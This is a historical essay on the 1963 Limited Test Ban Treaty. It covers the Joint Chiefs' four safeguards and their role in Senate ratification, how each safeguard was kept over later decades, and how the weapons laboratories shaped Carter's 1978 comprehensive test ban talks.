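By the time the Chiefs testified, the United States had also committed itself to the treaty. Senators asked each of them whether he would have supported it if negotiators had not yet initialled it. General Earle Wheeler of the Army thought he would probably have reached the same decision. Admiral David McDonald of the Navy said the initialling had not been decisive, and General David Shoup of the Marines had favoured the treaty beforehand. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said of a treaty still at the proposal stage, "I think I would recommend against it," according to *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*, a news agency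 report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. But since the government had signed the treaty, he recommended ratification.

LeMay's answer suggests that the safeguards were not enough to persuade him, and that he would have advised against the treaty if it had still been under discussion, even with the same four promises. His answer also casts doubt on McNamara's Senate testimony. McNamara said that the Chiefs agreed fully with the decision to seek the treaty, according to *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*, a news report from 13 August reposted by Realtime1960s.

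The safeguards did even less to win over General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force, and was not one of the Joint Chiefs. He testified against the treaty in a closed session without warning McNamara. Senator John Stennis said afterwards that Power doubted whether the United States "can or would" keep its nuclear superiority under the treaty. The word "would" matters because a promise to stay strong cannot reassure someone who doubts the government will keep it.

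The safeguards were therefore one of several reasons the Chiefs supported the treaty. They were the only one the administration could provide on request, since it had little control over relations between Moscow and Beijing.

### Stennis, Mansfield and Dirksen

The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 to 1, but Time reported that several senators in the majority had reserved the right to change their minds. The one dissenter, Russell Long of Louisiana, said he would probably vote for ratification if certain doubts were resolved.

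Senators had heard experts contradict one another for weeks. Thomas Kuchel, a California Republican, asked the chemist Willard Libby how to decide when scientists and military leaders were on both sides. Libby told Kuchel he would have to make up his own mind. Safeguards were easier to agree on than missile defence, and almost nobody at the hearings questioned the need for them. The administration said it would expand underground testing beyond its plans for fiscal year 1964. The discussion of safeguards became so intense that several witnesses said the treaty might speed up the arms race.

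The main organised resistance came from the Senate Armed Services Committee's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, which Stennis chaired. According to Time's *The Congress*, the subcommittee was handing out a 25-page report as the debate opened, in which six of its seven members warned of "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages". FAS thought the report's heavy military emphasis had weakened its effect, since it quoted only three American generals and a Soviet marshal. Stennis and Richard Russell, another powerful member of the Armed Services Committee, then came out against the treaty, apparently too late to change many votes.

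Papers Past's *Senate Begins Debate* reports that the debate began on 9 September, shortly after Kennedy promised to send his letter to Mansfield and Dirksen, the Democratic and Republican leaders. Kennedy wrote that he shared their wish to calm any fears among senators and the public, but believed his officials had already given the committees "fully adequate statements". Fulbright, too, presented the letter as confirmation of earlier testimony. On the safeguards, then, the letter mainly added the president's personal authority to promises the administration had already made.

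The Congressional Research Service considers Kennedy's assurances instrumental in securing Dirksen's support "and with it, that of the Senate". Dirksen had helped to request Kennedy's letter, and he read it to the Senate on 11 September. But the timing makes the claim less certain. FAS places Dirksen's declaration of support on the day the Stennis report came out. If that was 9 September, when the debate opened, he declared his support before the date on Kennedy's letter, though perhaps after Kennedy had agreed to write it.

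In his speech Dirksen admitted that he had begun with doubts and that some of his early opinions had not held up. He gave a moral reason for changing his mind. According to Time, he recited the numbers of Hiroshima's dead and injured and said he did not want his tombstone to record that he had known what happened there and "did not take a first step". A politician's speech is imperfect evidence of his motives, and Dirksen could have been moved by Hiroshima and still wanted a promise about underground tests before he voted. The letter also gave him something to show other Republicans.

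Itemlive's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013) claims that Kennedy won Dirksen's help with the treaty by dropping an investigation of Sherman Adams, who had been Eisenhower's chief of staff. An opinion column written fifty years later is weak evidence for a secret bargain.

### The fifteen votes

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 to 19, which was 14 votes more than the 66 needed for a two-thirds majority. Defeating it would have required 15 supporters to switch sides or 43 to stay away. The only absent senator, Clair Engle of California, was in hospital and had sent word that he would have voted yes, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. With his vote, the treaty would have had 81 votes and needed 67, so the margin would have been the same.

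The argument that the safeguards were decisive depends on the Chiefs having influenced Dirksen, and Dirksen other senators. Without the safeguards, the Chiefs might have testified against the treaty, and Stennis could have cited the country's highest-ranking officers instead of Power and a few others. Dirksen might then have kept his early doubts. To defeat the treaty, he would have needed to bring 14 other supporters with him, and some were reluctant. FAS noted that many members, including some in powerful committee positions, went along unwillingly and distrusted any agreement with the Soviet Union that could affect American security. Henry Jackson and Stuart Symington, whom colleagues respected on military matters, supported the treaty without much enthusiasm. *Time* wrote that Dirksen's support and speech had assured ratification.

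Other evidence suggests that the treaty was likely to pass anyway. In June, before the Moscow negotiations, William C. Foster (not Livermore's John Foster), the head of the government's disarmament agency, said of a test ban, "It would be tough, but we could get a treaty through the Senate" (*Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact*, Evening Star, 1963). He had a professional interest in sounding hopeful, and he may have been counting on the Chiefs' consent. In *Assaying the Test Ban*, the columnist William Henry Chamberlin thought the treaty's "innocuous character" was the best guarantee of ratification.

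Concern about fallout also won votes for the treaty. On 9 August, three days before the Chiefs issued their statement, the Texas Observer (1963) reported that Senator Ralph Yarborough had decided to support the treaty, and praised it as a step towards ending the pollution of water, air and soil. Vance Hartke of Indiana welcomed Kennedy's assurances that underground tests would continue and that the country would stay ready to resume other tests. But he also argued that the treaty might save infants from death and disability, and that it would have served a useful purpose even if it lasted only a day.

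Burr and Montford attribute the treaty's wide public approval to years of campaigning by anti-nuclear activists and to the White House's efforts. Kennedy also cited public support in his *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote on the Nuclear Test*. But Senator Dirksen's constituents had sent him a great many letters opposing the treaty, and he told the Senate that he owed them his own judgement.

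The safeguards did not win over some determined opponents. Frank Lausche of Ohio objected that the Soviet Union had broken many earlier agreements and that the treaty put the United States at a military disadvantage. On 19 September he predicted that the treaty would pass, and said it would have been more comfortable to follow the crowd. Willis Robertson of Virginia mentioned a newspaper report that all but five senators would vote for it. Both men spoke after the Chiefs and Kennedy had given their assurances, so these predictions don't show how the treaty would have fared without those assurances. The 14 votes beyond the required two-thirds don't show this either, because some of them may have come from senators whom the safeguards had reassured.

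Kennedy also wanted more than the required two-thirds. On 12 September, two days after the date on his letter, he asked senators for the "widest possible margin" to avoid impairing American leadership in the world, according to Realtime1960s. He may have meant the letter to enlarge a majority he already expected.

The letter alone probably did not save the treaty. By the time Kennedy wrote it, the Chiefs had supported ratification for four weeks and the committee had approved the treaty overwhelmingly. Fifteen supporters are unlikely to have changed sides because the president had not repeated in writing what his officials had said under questioning. Refusing the safeguards in August, however, would have risked the Chiefs' support, and their opposition could plausibly have lost the treaty 15 votes. The strongest argument that the safeguards saved the treaty is therefore their effect on the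 Chiefs.

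## Were the promises of 1963 kept?

The government kept some of the four safeguards much better than others. It continued testing underground until Congress stopped the tests in 1992, and it asked for money for new laboratory buildings within a month of the Senate vote. By 1965 it could have restarted some atmospheric tests two months after an order, but it began giving up that ability in 1969.

### The request of October 1963

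On 16 October 1963, three weeks after the Senate approved the treaty, the Atomic Energy Commission asked Congress to authorise 12 construction projects costing $17.9 million. It also planned to raise its fiscal year 1964 operating budget for weapons from $688.3 million to $783.0 million, an increase of nearly 14 per cent. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy examined the request at a hearing on 31 October.

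Much of the preparation came before Kennedy's letter to the Senate leaders. In late July the AEC asked the laboratories to plan for a return to atmospheric testing, and it collected their building requests on 22 and 23 August. On 29 August it sent a draft bill to the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed spending requests for the president.

The AEC needed no new appropriation for the operating increase. It used money left over from the previous year and savings that came mostly from buying less uranium. Testing and readiness gained $109.8 million, while other parts of the weapons programme lost $15.1 million.

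| Testing budget, fiscal year 1964 | Original | Revised | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground tests in the United States | $52.5 million | $93.9 million | $41.4 million |
| Readiness for tests overseas | $6.0 million | $73.2 million | $67.2 million |
| Laboratories' participation in tests | $35.5 million | $36.7 million | $1.2 million |

The biggest increase was for tests that the treaty had just forbidden. The laboratories' own share of the testing budget rose only slightly, to pay for materials used up in tests. The laboratories would benefit from the extra tests and new buildings, but most of the new operating money was for construction in Nevada and for aircraft, rockets and bases in the Pacific.

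### Safeguard A: underground testing

Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told the committee that the new plan included more underground tests than the original plan for the year. Censors removed the number of weapons tests from the printed record but left in seven tests for Plowshare, the peaceful explosives programme. The AEC also admitted that the higher budget for the "expanded" programme would only bring spending on underground tests back to about its level in fiscal year 1963.

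That level was already high. When underground testing restarted in fiscal year 1962, its annual cost rose from about $8 million to almost $100 million in eight to ten months. Chet Holifield, the California congressman who chaired the hearing, doubted that the laboratories could keep up the planned pace. Seaborg agreed that the number of tests was an upper limit, and probably more than the laboratories would want. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos said his laboratory would do all it sensibly could, but would not run tests it had not thought through.

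The United States kept testing underground at about the same pace for the rest of the decade. Excluding joint tests with Britain, it carried out 57 underground tests in 1962 and 43 in 1963, then 45 in 1964, 38 in 1965, 48 in 1966, 42 in 1967 and 56 in 1968. The pace fell by about half in the 1970s, with 24 tests in 1971 and 20 in 1976, and there were 14 in 1980.

A fall in the number of tests does not by itself show that a promise was broken. John Foster of Livermore warned the committee that the number of tests was a fair measure of effort only when the tests were similar in kind and size. Testing an explosion's effects on other equipment could take much more work than testing a new design, so the same staff and budget might produce fewer tests in one year than in another.

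The AEC tried to use underground tests for some of the work that the treaty had banned in the atmosphere, as General Taylor had asked. The revised budget included $10 million for equipment to study "hardening", the protection of weapons against nearby nuclear explosions. Seaborg said that the AEC would do as much of this research as possible underground. It planned to use Pahute Mesa, a remote part of the Nevada site, for larger explosions. When Representative Hosmer asked what to tell people in southern California who were worried about Hoover Dam, Major General Austin Betts, who ran the AEC's military division, didn't have a full answer ready.

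The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted underground tests 15 years later. Their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records the case they made in April 1978 against a complete ban. Besides the familiar reasons (finding faults in old warheads, arming new missiles and studying weapons effects), they wanted tests to help them replace weapons at the end of their lives and add devices to improve safety, security and control.

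The Joint Chiefs used the safeguards to defend the test programme inside the government. In March 1977 they argued that an "aggressive, comprehensive" programme was essential under the promises of 1963, and that it would be impossible until the National Security Council set up a procedure for reviewing and approving tests. That September the energy agency that had inherited the AEC's weapons work asked the president to approve a full year of tests. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported that request and another the following year. The testers still needed the president's approval for each programme, but they could cite Kennedy's public assurance when they asked for it.

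### Safeguard B: laboratories

Of the 12 construction projects, five were for Livermore, three for Los Alamos, three for Sandia and one for the Nevada test site. They included a radiochemistry building and a high-temperature chemistry laboratory, but also a cafeteria extension and more room for electricians.

General Betts said the reason for hurrying was that the country had deliberately decided "to show the people in the laboratory that weapons work is still important". Hosmer asked whether the buildings were partly "eyeball evidence" to encourage the best scientists, and Betts said "partly". The AEC later warned in writing that the laboratories would take any delay in passing the bill as a sign that the government was not carrying out its policy.

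Some members of the committee thought the laboratories were taking advantage of the treaty. The project the committee questioned most closely was an occupational health laboratory for Los Alamos. The Bureau of the Budget had already turned it down, reasoning that the staff had somewhere to work, though it was crowded, and that waiting would not directly hold back the weapons programme. The AEC had earlier struck out the cafeteria, the electricians' workshop, a library for secret reports at Sandia and part of the Nevada project. John Anderson, a congressman from Illinois, asked whether officials were "just resurrecting things" now that the government was willing to spend. Thomas Morris, whose state of New Mexico would get the health laboratory, wasn't sure that making people feel appreciated was a good enough reason to build it.

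Their suspicion was partly right. Betts could not name any new weapons work that required the health laboratory, and the AEC rejected none of the laboratories' requests. But the need for better buildings was real. Livermore had staff in trailers and wartime barracks, and Bradbury described the wooden building at the front of his plutonium plant as "a pretty sorry structure". The safeguards had moved old requests up the queue. This was a reasonable way to keep a promise of modern facilities, and a quick one, because the laboratories already had lists. It was also cheap, since the 12 projects would cost $17.9 million over four years, about as much as the $17.8 million that the AEC expected to spend on measuring instruments in aircraft.

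Even with the buildings, the laboratories might not keep their staff. Foster told the committee that Livermore had hired more people with doctorates in the past year than in any earlier one, but that he didn't know how the next year would go "under these new conditions". Livermore's scientists with doctorates were under 40 on average, and other employers wanted them. Foster hoped to build up several fields of basic science over the following years, and agreed with Hosmer that keeping good people would take continuing effort.

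A new graduate school was part of his answer. The University of California, which ran Livermore for the government, had set up a department of applied science at its Davis campus that would use classrooms, equipment and instructors at the laboratory. The department would train people in science and engineering, and the AEC hoped many of them would later join Livermore. Laboratory employees could also study there. About 85 students enrolled in the first autumn. Edward Teller was in line to chair the department by June 1963, before he testified against the treaty.

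The school served the purpose of Safeguard B. The AEC had told Congress that it approved of the plan on 6 June 1963, before negotiators finished the treaty, so the school was not a reward for accepting it. The university paid for what it used, so the school cost the AEC nothing. The agreement would expire no later than September 1967, and the AEC could end it sooner if it needed the facilities for its own work.

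### Safeguard C: readiness to test in the atmosphere

The readiness programme began with a large, detailed budget. The AEC expected to spend $121.2 million over about 20 months: $3.9 million in fiscal year 1963, $73.2 million in 1964 and $44.1 million in 1965. The money was for:

- rockets, instruments and other preparations for high-altitude tests ($37.3 million)
- equipment and practice flights for tests of new weapon designs ($28.0 million)
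- construction on Johnston Island and elsewhere in the Pacific ($22.1 million)
- measuring instruments in high-speed aircraft ($17.8 million)
- preparations for special tests of weapons effects ($11.5 million)
- maintenance and operations ($4.4 million)

The Defense Department was spending another $42 million on construction at Johnston Island, mostly on dredging to enlarge the island. Once everything was in place, the AEC thought it could stay ready for $20 million to $25 million a year. That estimate, which excluded the Defense Department's costs, was about 3 per cent of the AEC's revised operating budget for weapons.

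Seaborg promised the response times Taylor had set, from two months for proof tests to six months for effects tests. He said that these applied only to the first test of each kind, and that others would take longer. He and Hosmer also pointed out that a single round of spending would not be enough, because equipment would become obsolete and need continual replacement.

Judged by Taylor's shortest target, the government at first kept its word, and did so within two years. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities FY-1971* (1970), by 1965 the United States could drop test devices from aircraft and carry out some missile launches two months after an order. Its testers then maintained and practised this ability, although they never had to use it for real.

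Three NC-135 aircraft served as flying laboratories. Sandia fitted them with instruments, the Air Force flew them from Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, and scientists from all three weapons laboratories went on the practice missions. The scientists realised that they could also use the aircraft to observe solar eclipses, cosmic rays and the upper atmosphere, and the AEC allowed it. On the first eclipse mission, from Pago Pago in 1965, one aircraft stayed in the moon's full shadow for 160 seconds. The research gave the crews regular work and kept the instruments in use while the crews waited for an order to test.

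By 1968 the military wanted different information from tests, and a new national plan that October shifted the emphasis from bombs dropped by aircraft to high-altitude explosions, mainly to test warheads for defence against ballistic missiles. The plan listed possible tests that could take place between two months and two years after an order, including experiments on electromagnetic pulses, water waves, craters and the survival of hardened structures. Readiness for the tests envisaged in 1963 was no longer enough, because high-altitude tests needed rockets and more complicated instruments.

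In October 1969, a year after adopting this more ambitious plan, the AEC and the Defense Department decided to spend less and accept a slower return to testing. Officials blamed a combination of technical reasons and pressure on the budget. They made these cuts:

- The Air Force would take over Johnston Atoll, which includes Johnston Island, and maintain the test facilities there at the lowest practical level. The testers kept a right to return.
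- The AEC would lend out its facilities in Hawaii or maintain them at a similar level.
- The test site on the Hawaiian island of Kauai would stay open but would no longer keep a stock of rockets for collecting samples from explosions.
- Aircraft operations would shrink, and new instruments would go no further than prototypes until someone ordered a test.
- Contractor support would fall by about half.
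- The two agencies would stop their joint practice exercises.

The officials acknowledged that starting testing and finishing a series would both take longer. They still thought the programme could provide the answers the country needed, but said the time available would go "a long way in determining its success or failure".

A year later the Atomic Energy Commission had disposed of much of the equipment, including construction machinery on Johnston Atoll and in Hawaii, as well as vehicles, workshop tools and furniture that it had no current use for. It would have to buy or borrow most of what it needed if testing resumed. Planning suffered less, with at least seven committees and working groups still dealing with aircraft, hazards, logistics and other parts of a possible return to testing. One of them kept the master copy of the plans.

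Under the 1970 directive, the next national plan was expected to allow five to six months for early tests of new devices and 12 to 14 months for high-altitude tests of Spartan, a missile defence weapon. Taylor had wanted the first kind of test within about three months and the second within about six. The new target for Spartan was longer than the American delay after the Soviet tests of 1961, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Spartan tests would have been more complicated than many of those in 1962. Still, the United States would have waited longest for the Spartan tests, which it had recently decided were the most important.

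The government avoided some of the mistakes it had made at Eniwetok. It kept the right to return to its bases, and in September 1970 it planned a trial rocket launch from Johnston Atoll with a temporary task force modelled on the one from 1962. The cuts also did not clearly break Kennedy's promise, because he had offered a "posture of readiness" without a deadline and Taylor's criteria allowed for reasonable costs.

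By the mid-1970s the government had little interest in the programme. Funding fell sharply, the Air Force withdrew much of its support, and the programme in its original form ended in 1975. President Gerald Ford removed the word "promptly" from the requirement to be able to resume atmospheric tests, and by 1976 it called only for a "basic capability" to do so. In 1993 Congress banned spending even on that capability.

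### Safeguard D: monitoring

Six members of the Joint Committee inspected American detection stations around the world in the autumn of 1963. Senator John Pastore, the committee's chairman, said they came back more confident that the United States would detect a violation, though the system still needed improvement. The Defense Department was mainly responsible for this work, and in November it was still reviewing its plans and costs.

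A monitoring system could be good enough for the 1963 treaty but not for a complete ban, which would also require the United States to detect small underground explosions. In June 1978 the Joint Chiefs objected that a proposed network of seismic stations in the Soviet Union would leave a ban on all tests "essentially unverifiable". Their objection was about verifying a complete ban, so it is not evidence that the government had neglected monitoring for the 1963 treaty.

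### The Chiefs' report cards

The Joint Chiefs of Staff regularly reported to the defense secretary on whether the government was meeting the safeguards. Their fifteenth report, delivered on 19 July 1977, covered July 1975 to September 1976. They rated support for underground testing and for the laboratories as only "marginally adequate", but support for readiness as adequate. They wanted more money for the weapons laboratories and continued support for the Defense Department's own laboratories.

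These ratings are surprising, since underground tests were continuing at about 20 a year while the atmospheric readiness programme had shrunk to very little. The Chiefs were probably comparing each safeguard with what the government required at the time. Ford had lowered the requirement for readiness, so a small programme could satisfy it. The Chiefs still expected underground testing to be comprehensive and aggressive, so even a much larger programme could fall short. An "adequate" rating in 1977 therefore doesn't mean that the country could have met Taylor's 1963 deadlines.

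The reports had some value because they made the Chiefs review the promises regularly, long after Kennedy, McNamara and Taylor had left office, and gave them an occasion to ask for money. But the Chiefs could only advise, and a poor rating did not release any funds. The reports could also be slow to arrive. The one on a period that ended in September 1976 reached the defense secretary almost ten months later.

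In the same report, the Chiefs discussed the complete test ban that the Carter administration was then pursuing. Without underground tests, they wrote, the laboratories' work would become critical to keeping the nuclear deterrent viable, and the government should put more emphasis on laboratories and monitoring. In June 1978 they considered a three-year ban. They thought safeguards could offset some of its risks if, among other things, the safeguards assured that testing would resume when the treaty expired, because they no longer considered a general ability to resume enough.

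### Why testing outlasted readiness

Underground testing regularly benefited several groups. The armed services got warheads for new missiles, the laboratories got data and interesting work, and the Nevada site got construction contracts. If a president cut the programme, each of them would notice quickly and could complain to Congress. No group benefited in the same way from readiness for atmospheric tests. That readiness would be useful mainly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or the United States left it, so officials could cut it to save money immediately, accepting a risk that might never materialise.

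Idle equipment also lost its usefulness faster than equipment in use. By 1965 the testers could drop bombs from aircraft at two months' notice, but in 1968 the military most wanted high-altitude tests. Underground testers could adjust their methods from one test to the next, while readiness planners had to guess which tests a future president would order and then buy equipment for them. The two programmes also competed for the same people. Foster told Congress in 1963 that his laboratory had a more or less fixed amount of effort to divide between underground tests and readiness, and that the balance would change over time.

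The parts of the readiness programme that best survived the cuts often had another use. The aircraft also flew scientific research missions. The Air Force had its own programme on Johnston Atoll. The AEC could use its equipment for measuring water waves to support Cannikin, an underground test in Alaska, and its radiation safety team to help monitor food and water at Bikini, where the United States had once tested bombs. Related work had helped the laboratories in the same way during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

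Readiness may also have declined because the country needed it less. The Soviet Union did not resume atmospheric testing, and by 1974 the treaty had lasted more than ten years and looked likely to hold. The smaller Soviet threat may explain why nobody rebuilt the programme in the 1970s. But the largest cuts to the original programme came in 1969, when the military had just drawn up a longer list of atmospheric tests it might want, and the officials who made the cuts gave technical and budgetary reasons.

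Permission to keep working gave the laboratories a programme that the armed services had their own reasons to defend, but it did not guarantee generous funding, as the ratings of 1977 show. The programme's protection depended on underground tests remaining legal, and Congress suspended them in 1992.

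## Why was testing halted in 1992 without the laboratories' consent?

Congress halted American nuclear tests in October 1992 by adding an amendment to a spending bill, which needed neither the laboratories' support nor a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In 1978, President Jimmy Carter had tried to make a complete ban acceptable to the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He shortened the term of the treaty he was negotiating and planned to announce that testing would resume when it expired unless studies showed that tests were unnecessary. The Chiefs still thought the military risks were serious.

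### What a complete ban would take away

In 1963 the government could offer the laboratories underground tests in place of atmospheric ones. A complete ban would stop underground tests too, so the government could not keep Safeguard A under such a ban.

Underground tests had also turned out to be more useful than anyone could be sure of in 1963. The Congressional Research Service quotes Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, who said in 1971 that without them the country would have had systems perhaps only "a fraction as effective" against defended targets, instead of two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III. Because the government had kept its promise to test underground, the laboratories and the armed services had more to lose from a ban on those tests.

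The Chiefs thought the military case for a ban had weakened as well. In March 1977 they argued that the United States had adopted the goal of a ban when it was clearly ahead of the Soviet Union and a ban would have slowed Soviet efforts to catch up. Now that the two countries were roughly equal, a ban might leave the United States unable to respond to Soviet weapons that its intelligence services had not yet noticed, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980).

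Money could make up for some of the losses. Without tests to confirm designs that used little plutonium or enriched uranium, the government would have to adapt older designs that used more, and might have to spend up to $2 billion on extra material. The Chiefs wanted it to consider increasing production, and to finish testing warheads for key systems before any ban took effect. But they did not believe that research could replace tests. In December 1977 they criticised a Pentagon paper for suggesting that new technology might keep warheads reliable, much the same hope on which stockpile stewardship later depended. They warned against relying on "speculation as to future enhanced technological capabilities".

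### The Carter talks and the opposition at home

Formal talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in October 1977. The main early obstacle was that the Soviet Union insisted on an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions. According to Leonard (2017), Carter's advisers thought one reason was that Igor Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation, also ran the Soviet programme of peaceful explosions. They advised Carter to press the Soviet leadership directly. On 2 November Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, gave up the exception and proposed a three-year ban on weapons tests and a halt to peaceful explosions for the same period.

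Carter then met resistance from his own officials. In March 1978 Donald Kerr, who oversaw weapons work at the Department of Energy, told the House Armed Services Committee that a complete ban would harm national security. Leonard attributes Kerr's testimony to the department's interest in continued testing. Kerr also said a ban would not directly stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, because they could deploy simple designs without testing. According to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*, Carter's arms control officials argued, however, that a country would "need to demonstrate its capability with a test" to win the full prestige of having nuclear weapons.

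In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the defense secretary, Harold Brown, that they could not support any ban without enough testing to maintain confidence in the stockpile. They also rejected a permanent ban with regular reviews, at which the United States could ask to amend the treaty if a serious fault appeared. They thought a fault might disable a whole type of warhead before the review, and they doubted that the government would reveal such a weakness at an international conference to argue for more tests.

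Britain had meanwhile suggested a treaty with a fixed term. Carter's senior advisers discussed the idea on 2 May. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* shows that they treated the morale of laboratory staff as a reason for choosing one treaty over another. Brown, a former director of Livermore, wanted the United States to declare that it planned to resume testing when the treaty ended. He said that this would make it easier to keep laboratory staff and would be more acceptable to Congress. Anyone who wanted to extend the treaty would then have to argue for it. The State Department and the disarmament agency worried that this declaration would weaken the treaty's effect on other countries.

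Everyone at the meeting except the Chiefs could accept a fixed term, though with reservations. General David Jones, their acting chairman, cited the laboratory directors' view that they could not maintain adequate confidence in the stockpile without testing. He then acknowledged that they had been commenting on a permanent treaty. The White House agreed to ask the directors about a temporary one.

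On 20 May Carter decided to seek a five-year ban. He would tell the Senate that the United States intended to resume testing afterwards, only for safety and reliability, unless testing proved unnecessary. Ten days later, after talking to the directors again, the Chiefs objected. They agreed with the directors that the laboratories were unlikely to keep enough skilled scientists and engineers through a five-year halt, "even under the incentives of a strong safeguards program".

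This directly challenged the idea of compensation, but it was also a forecast from people with an interest in testing. The laboratories had come through the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, but a five-year halt would have been longer, and everyone in 1958 had known that the moratorium might end at any time. The Federation of American Scientists' FAS Public Interest Report welcomed Carter's decision and questioned the directors' more basic assumption that the country had to keep the weapons laboratories open indefinitely.

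### What Agnew and Batzel won from Carter

James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, arranged for the laboratory directors Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore to put their case to President Carter in person. The meeting lasted almost two hours. In Los Alamos Science's *Harold Agnew Speaks Out*, Agnew claims that he and Batzel "turned Carter around" and that because of them the president did not introduce a ban he had been planning. As evidence, he says they made many enemies on the other side.

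Government documents support a smaller claim. At a White House meeting on 12 June, Schlesinger said that if tests of a kiloton or more were forbidden, the laboratories' ability to retain their capabilities would depend on whether the treaty lasted three years or five. Carter had already ruled out tests of that size, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, but an aide said that the president could be asked to reconsider the treaty's length. Carter did so. He wrote "ok" on new instructions, which Brzezinski's *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC* sets out over the name of Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. They contained several concessions to the laboratories and the Chiefs:

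- The treaty would last three years instead of five, and then end automatically.
- Carter would state his intention to resume testing afterwards, unless "a vigorous safeguards program" and further studies showed that this was unnecessary.
- Any later limit on testing would need the Senate's approval.
- The laboratories could carry out experiments with a nuclear yield of less than 100 pounds of explosive, as well as research on laser fusion.
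- Officials would write a detailed Safeguards Plan by the end of July.

The Chiefs had complained that the May plan would allow tests only for safety and reliability once the treaty ended, which would hold back new weapons. By the end of June they understood that testing would resume with no restriction on its purpose, though still with a limit on size.

The directors therefore won a shorter ban, but they did not persuade Carter to abandon it, and the talks continued for more than two years. The effect of their meeting is also hard to separate from other pressure on him, since Schlesinger and the Chiefs were making similar arguments. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, also cites doubts about ratification, scientists' doubts and vigorous lobbying as reasons for the administration's hesitation. He noticed that opponents had shifted their main argument from whether the United States could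 detect cheating to whether its own warheads would keep working.

The concessions eased the laboratories' concerns but did not remove them. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President's Assistant*, Schlesinger reported that three years was "clearly preferable" for preserving design skills, but that good people would be hard to motivate under either term. To limit the losses, the government would have to provide "tangible assurances" that it was determined to test again, and the resources to restart a meaningful programme. The Chiefs wanted similar guarantees, including annual funding to prepare for new tests. They thought the tiny permitted experiments would help designers stay in practice only slightly and would not solve problems in the stockpile.

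The laboratories most wanted a definite end to the halt. A larger budget would support them through three years without tests, but a designer deciding whether to stay also needed to know if there would be anything to test afterwards.

The promise to resume testing weakened the diplomatic case for the ban. Carter hoped that a ban would discourage other countries from developing nuclear weapons, and India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, had told him that India would give up peaceful nuclear explosions if the treaty banned all explosions, with no exceptions for the nuclear powers. It was harder to ask India for permanent restraint while announcing that American tests would probably start again. In June 1978 the Chiefs had insisted on a guarantee that testing would resume. This concession was meant to make the treaty safer for the laboratories, but it gave the Chiefs another reason to doubt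 the treaty's value. In September they questioned whether a ban of three to five years, with an announced option to resume, would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

The negotiators still made progress. The National Academies describe a draft under which the United States and the Soviet Union would each accept ten unmanned seismic stations, and any country could ask to inspect the site of a suspicious event. The negotiators had not agreed how many stations Britain would accept, or whether the treaty could simply be renewed after three years. They had also put off deciding how small an explosion had to be to escape the ban.

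These problems looked solvable, but Carter put his other arms treaty, SALT II, first. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the Senate stopped considering SALT II and the chance of a test ban disappeared. The talks broke off after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, and his administration did not resume them. The laboratories had helped delay and shorten Carter's treaty, but they were only part of the reason he failed to complete it.

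### Could the warheads last without tests?

The laboratories argued that a ban would hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union because American warheads were more refined. Designers had tried to get the most yield from the least weight, which left less room for error. Soviet missiles could carry heavier warheads, built to coarser standards, which might tolerate small changes better. In May 1978 the directors told the Chiefs that the most modern American warheads could not be maintained without nuclear tests.

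Their greatest concern was the boosted primary, in which a small amount of fusion gas increases the force of the fission explosion. If the primary is too weak, it may fail to set off the rest of the weapon. Schlesinger's summer memorandum was more moderate than what the directors had told the Chiefs. He rated the probability that critical weapons would develop such a fault as "low", but he was discussing a three-year ban, so the two statements do not necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that the danger depended heavily on the length of the halt, which a general claim that warheads needed testing did not make clear.

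Norris Bradbury, the former Los Alamos director who had supported the 1963 treaty, disagreed with his successor. In August 1978 he wrote to Carter with the physicist Richard Garwin and Carson Mark, another Los Alamos veteran. They argued that the laboratories had kept stockpiled weapons reliable almost entirely without nuclear tests. Engineers took warheads apart, inspected them and tested the components, then repaired or rebuilt whatever had deteriorated. The laboratories had seldom exploded a weapon from the stockpile just to check that it still worked.

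Bradbury and his colleagues described how the laboratories had normally looked after old warheads, while Agnew and Batzel worried about the unusual case in which inspection would not be enough. Both sides could be right about the past, but they disagreed about how much risk the country should accept and whether a rebuilt warhead would match the original closely enough to be trusted without a test.

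Members of Congress later had their own expert help. Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, wrote reports for supporters of a ban, rebutting the laboratories' arguments on safety and reliability, according to von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, argued against further tests in 1993, so he took part in the dispute he describes.

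The argument over safety concerned accidents that scatter plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion. In 1966 an American bomber carrying four nuclear bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain. The chemical explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact and spread plutonium over fields near the village of Palomares. About 1,600 US servicemen spent almost three months cleaning up. A less sensitive explosive would make such accidents less likely, but fitting it to an existing warhead could require a new design and new tests.

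The Navy did not want this explosive in its submarine missiles because it could make the warheads larger and heavier, which would reduce the missiles' range. The Navy had also never had an accident of this kind. The laboratories could offer to test a safer warhead, but the tests would serve little purpose if the Navy refused to adopt it.

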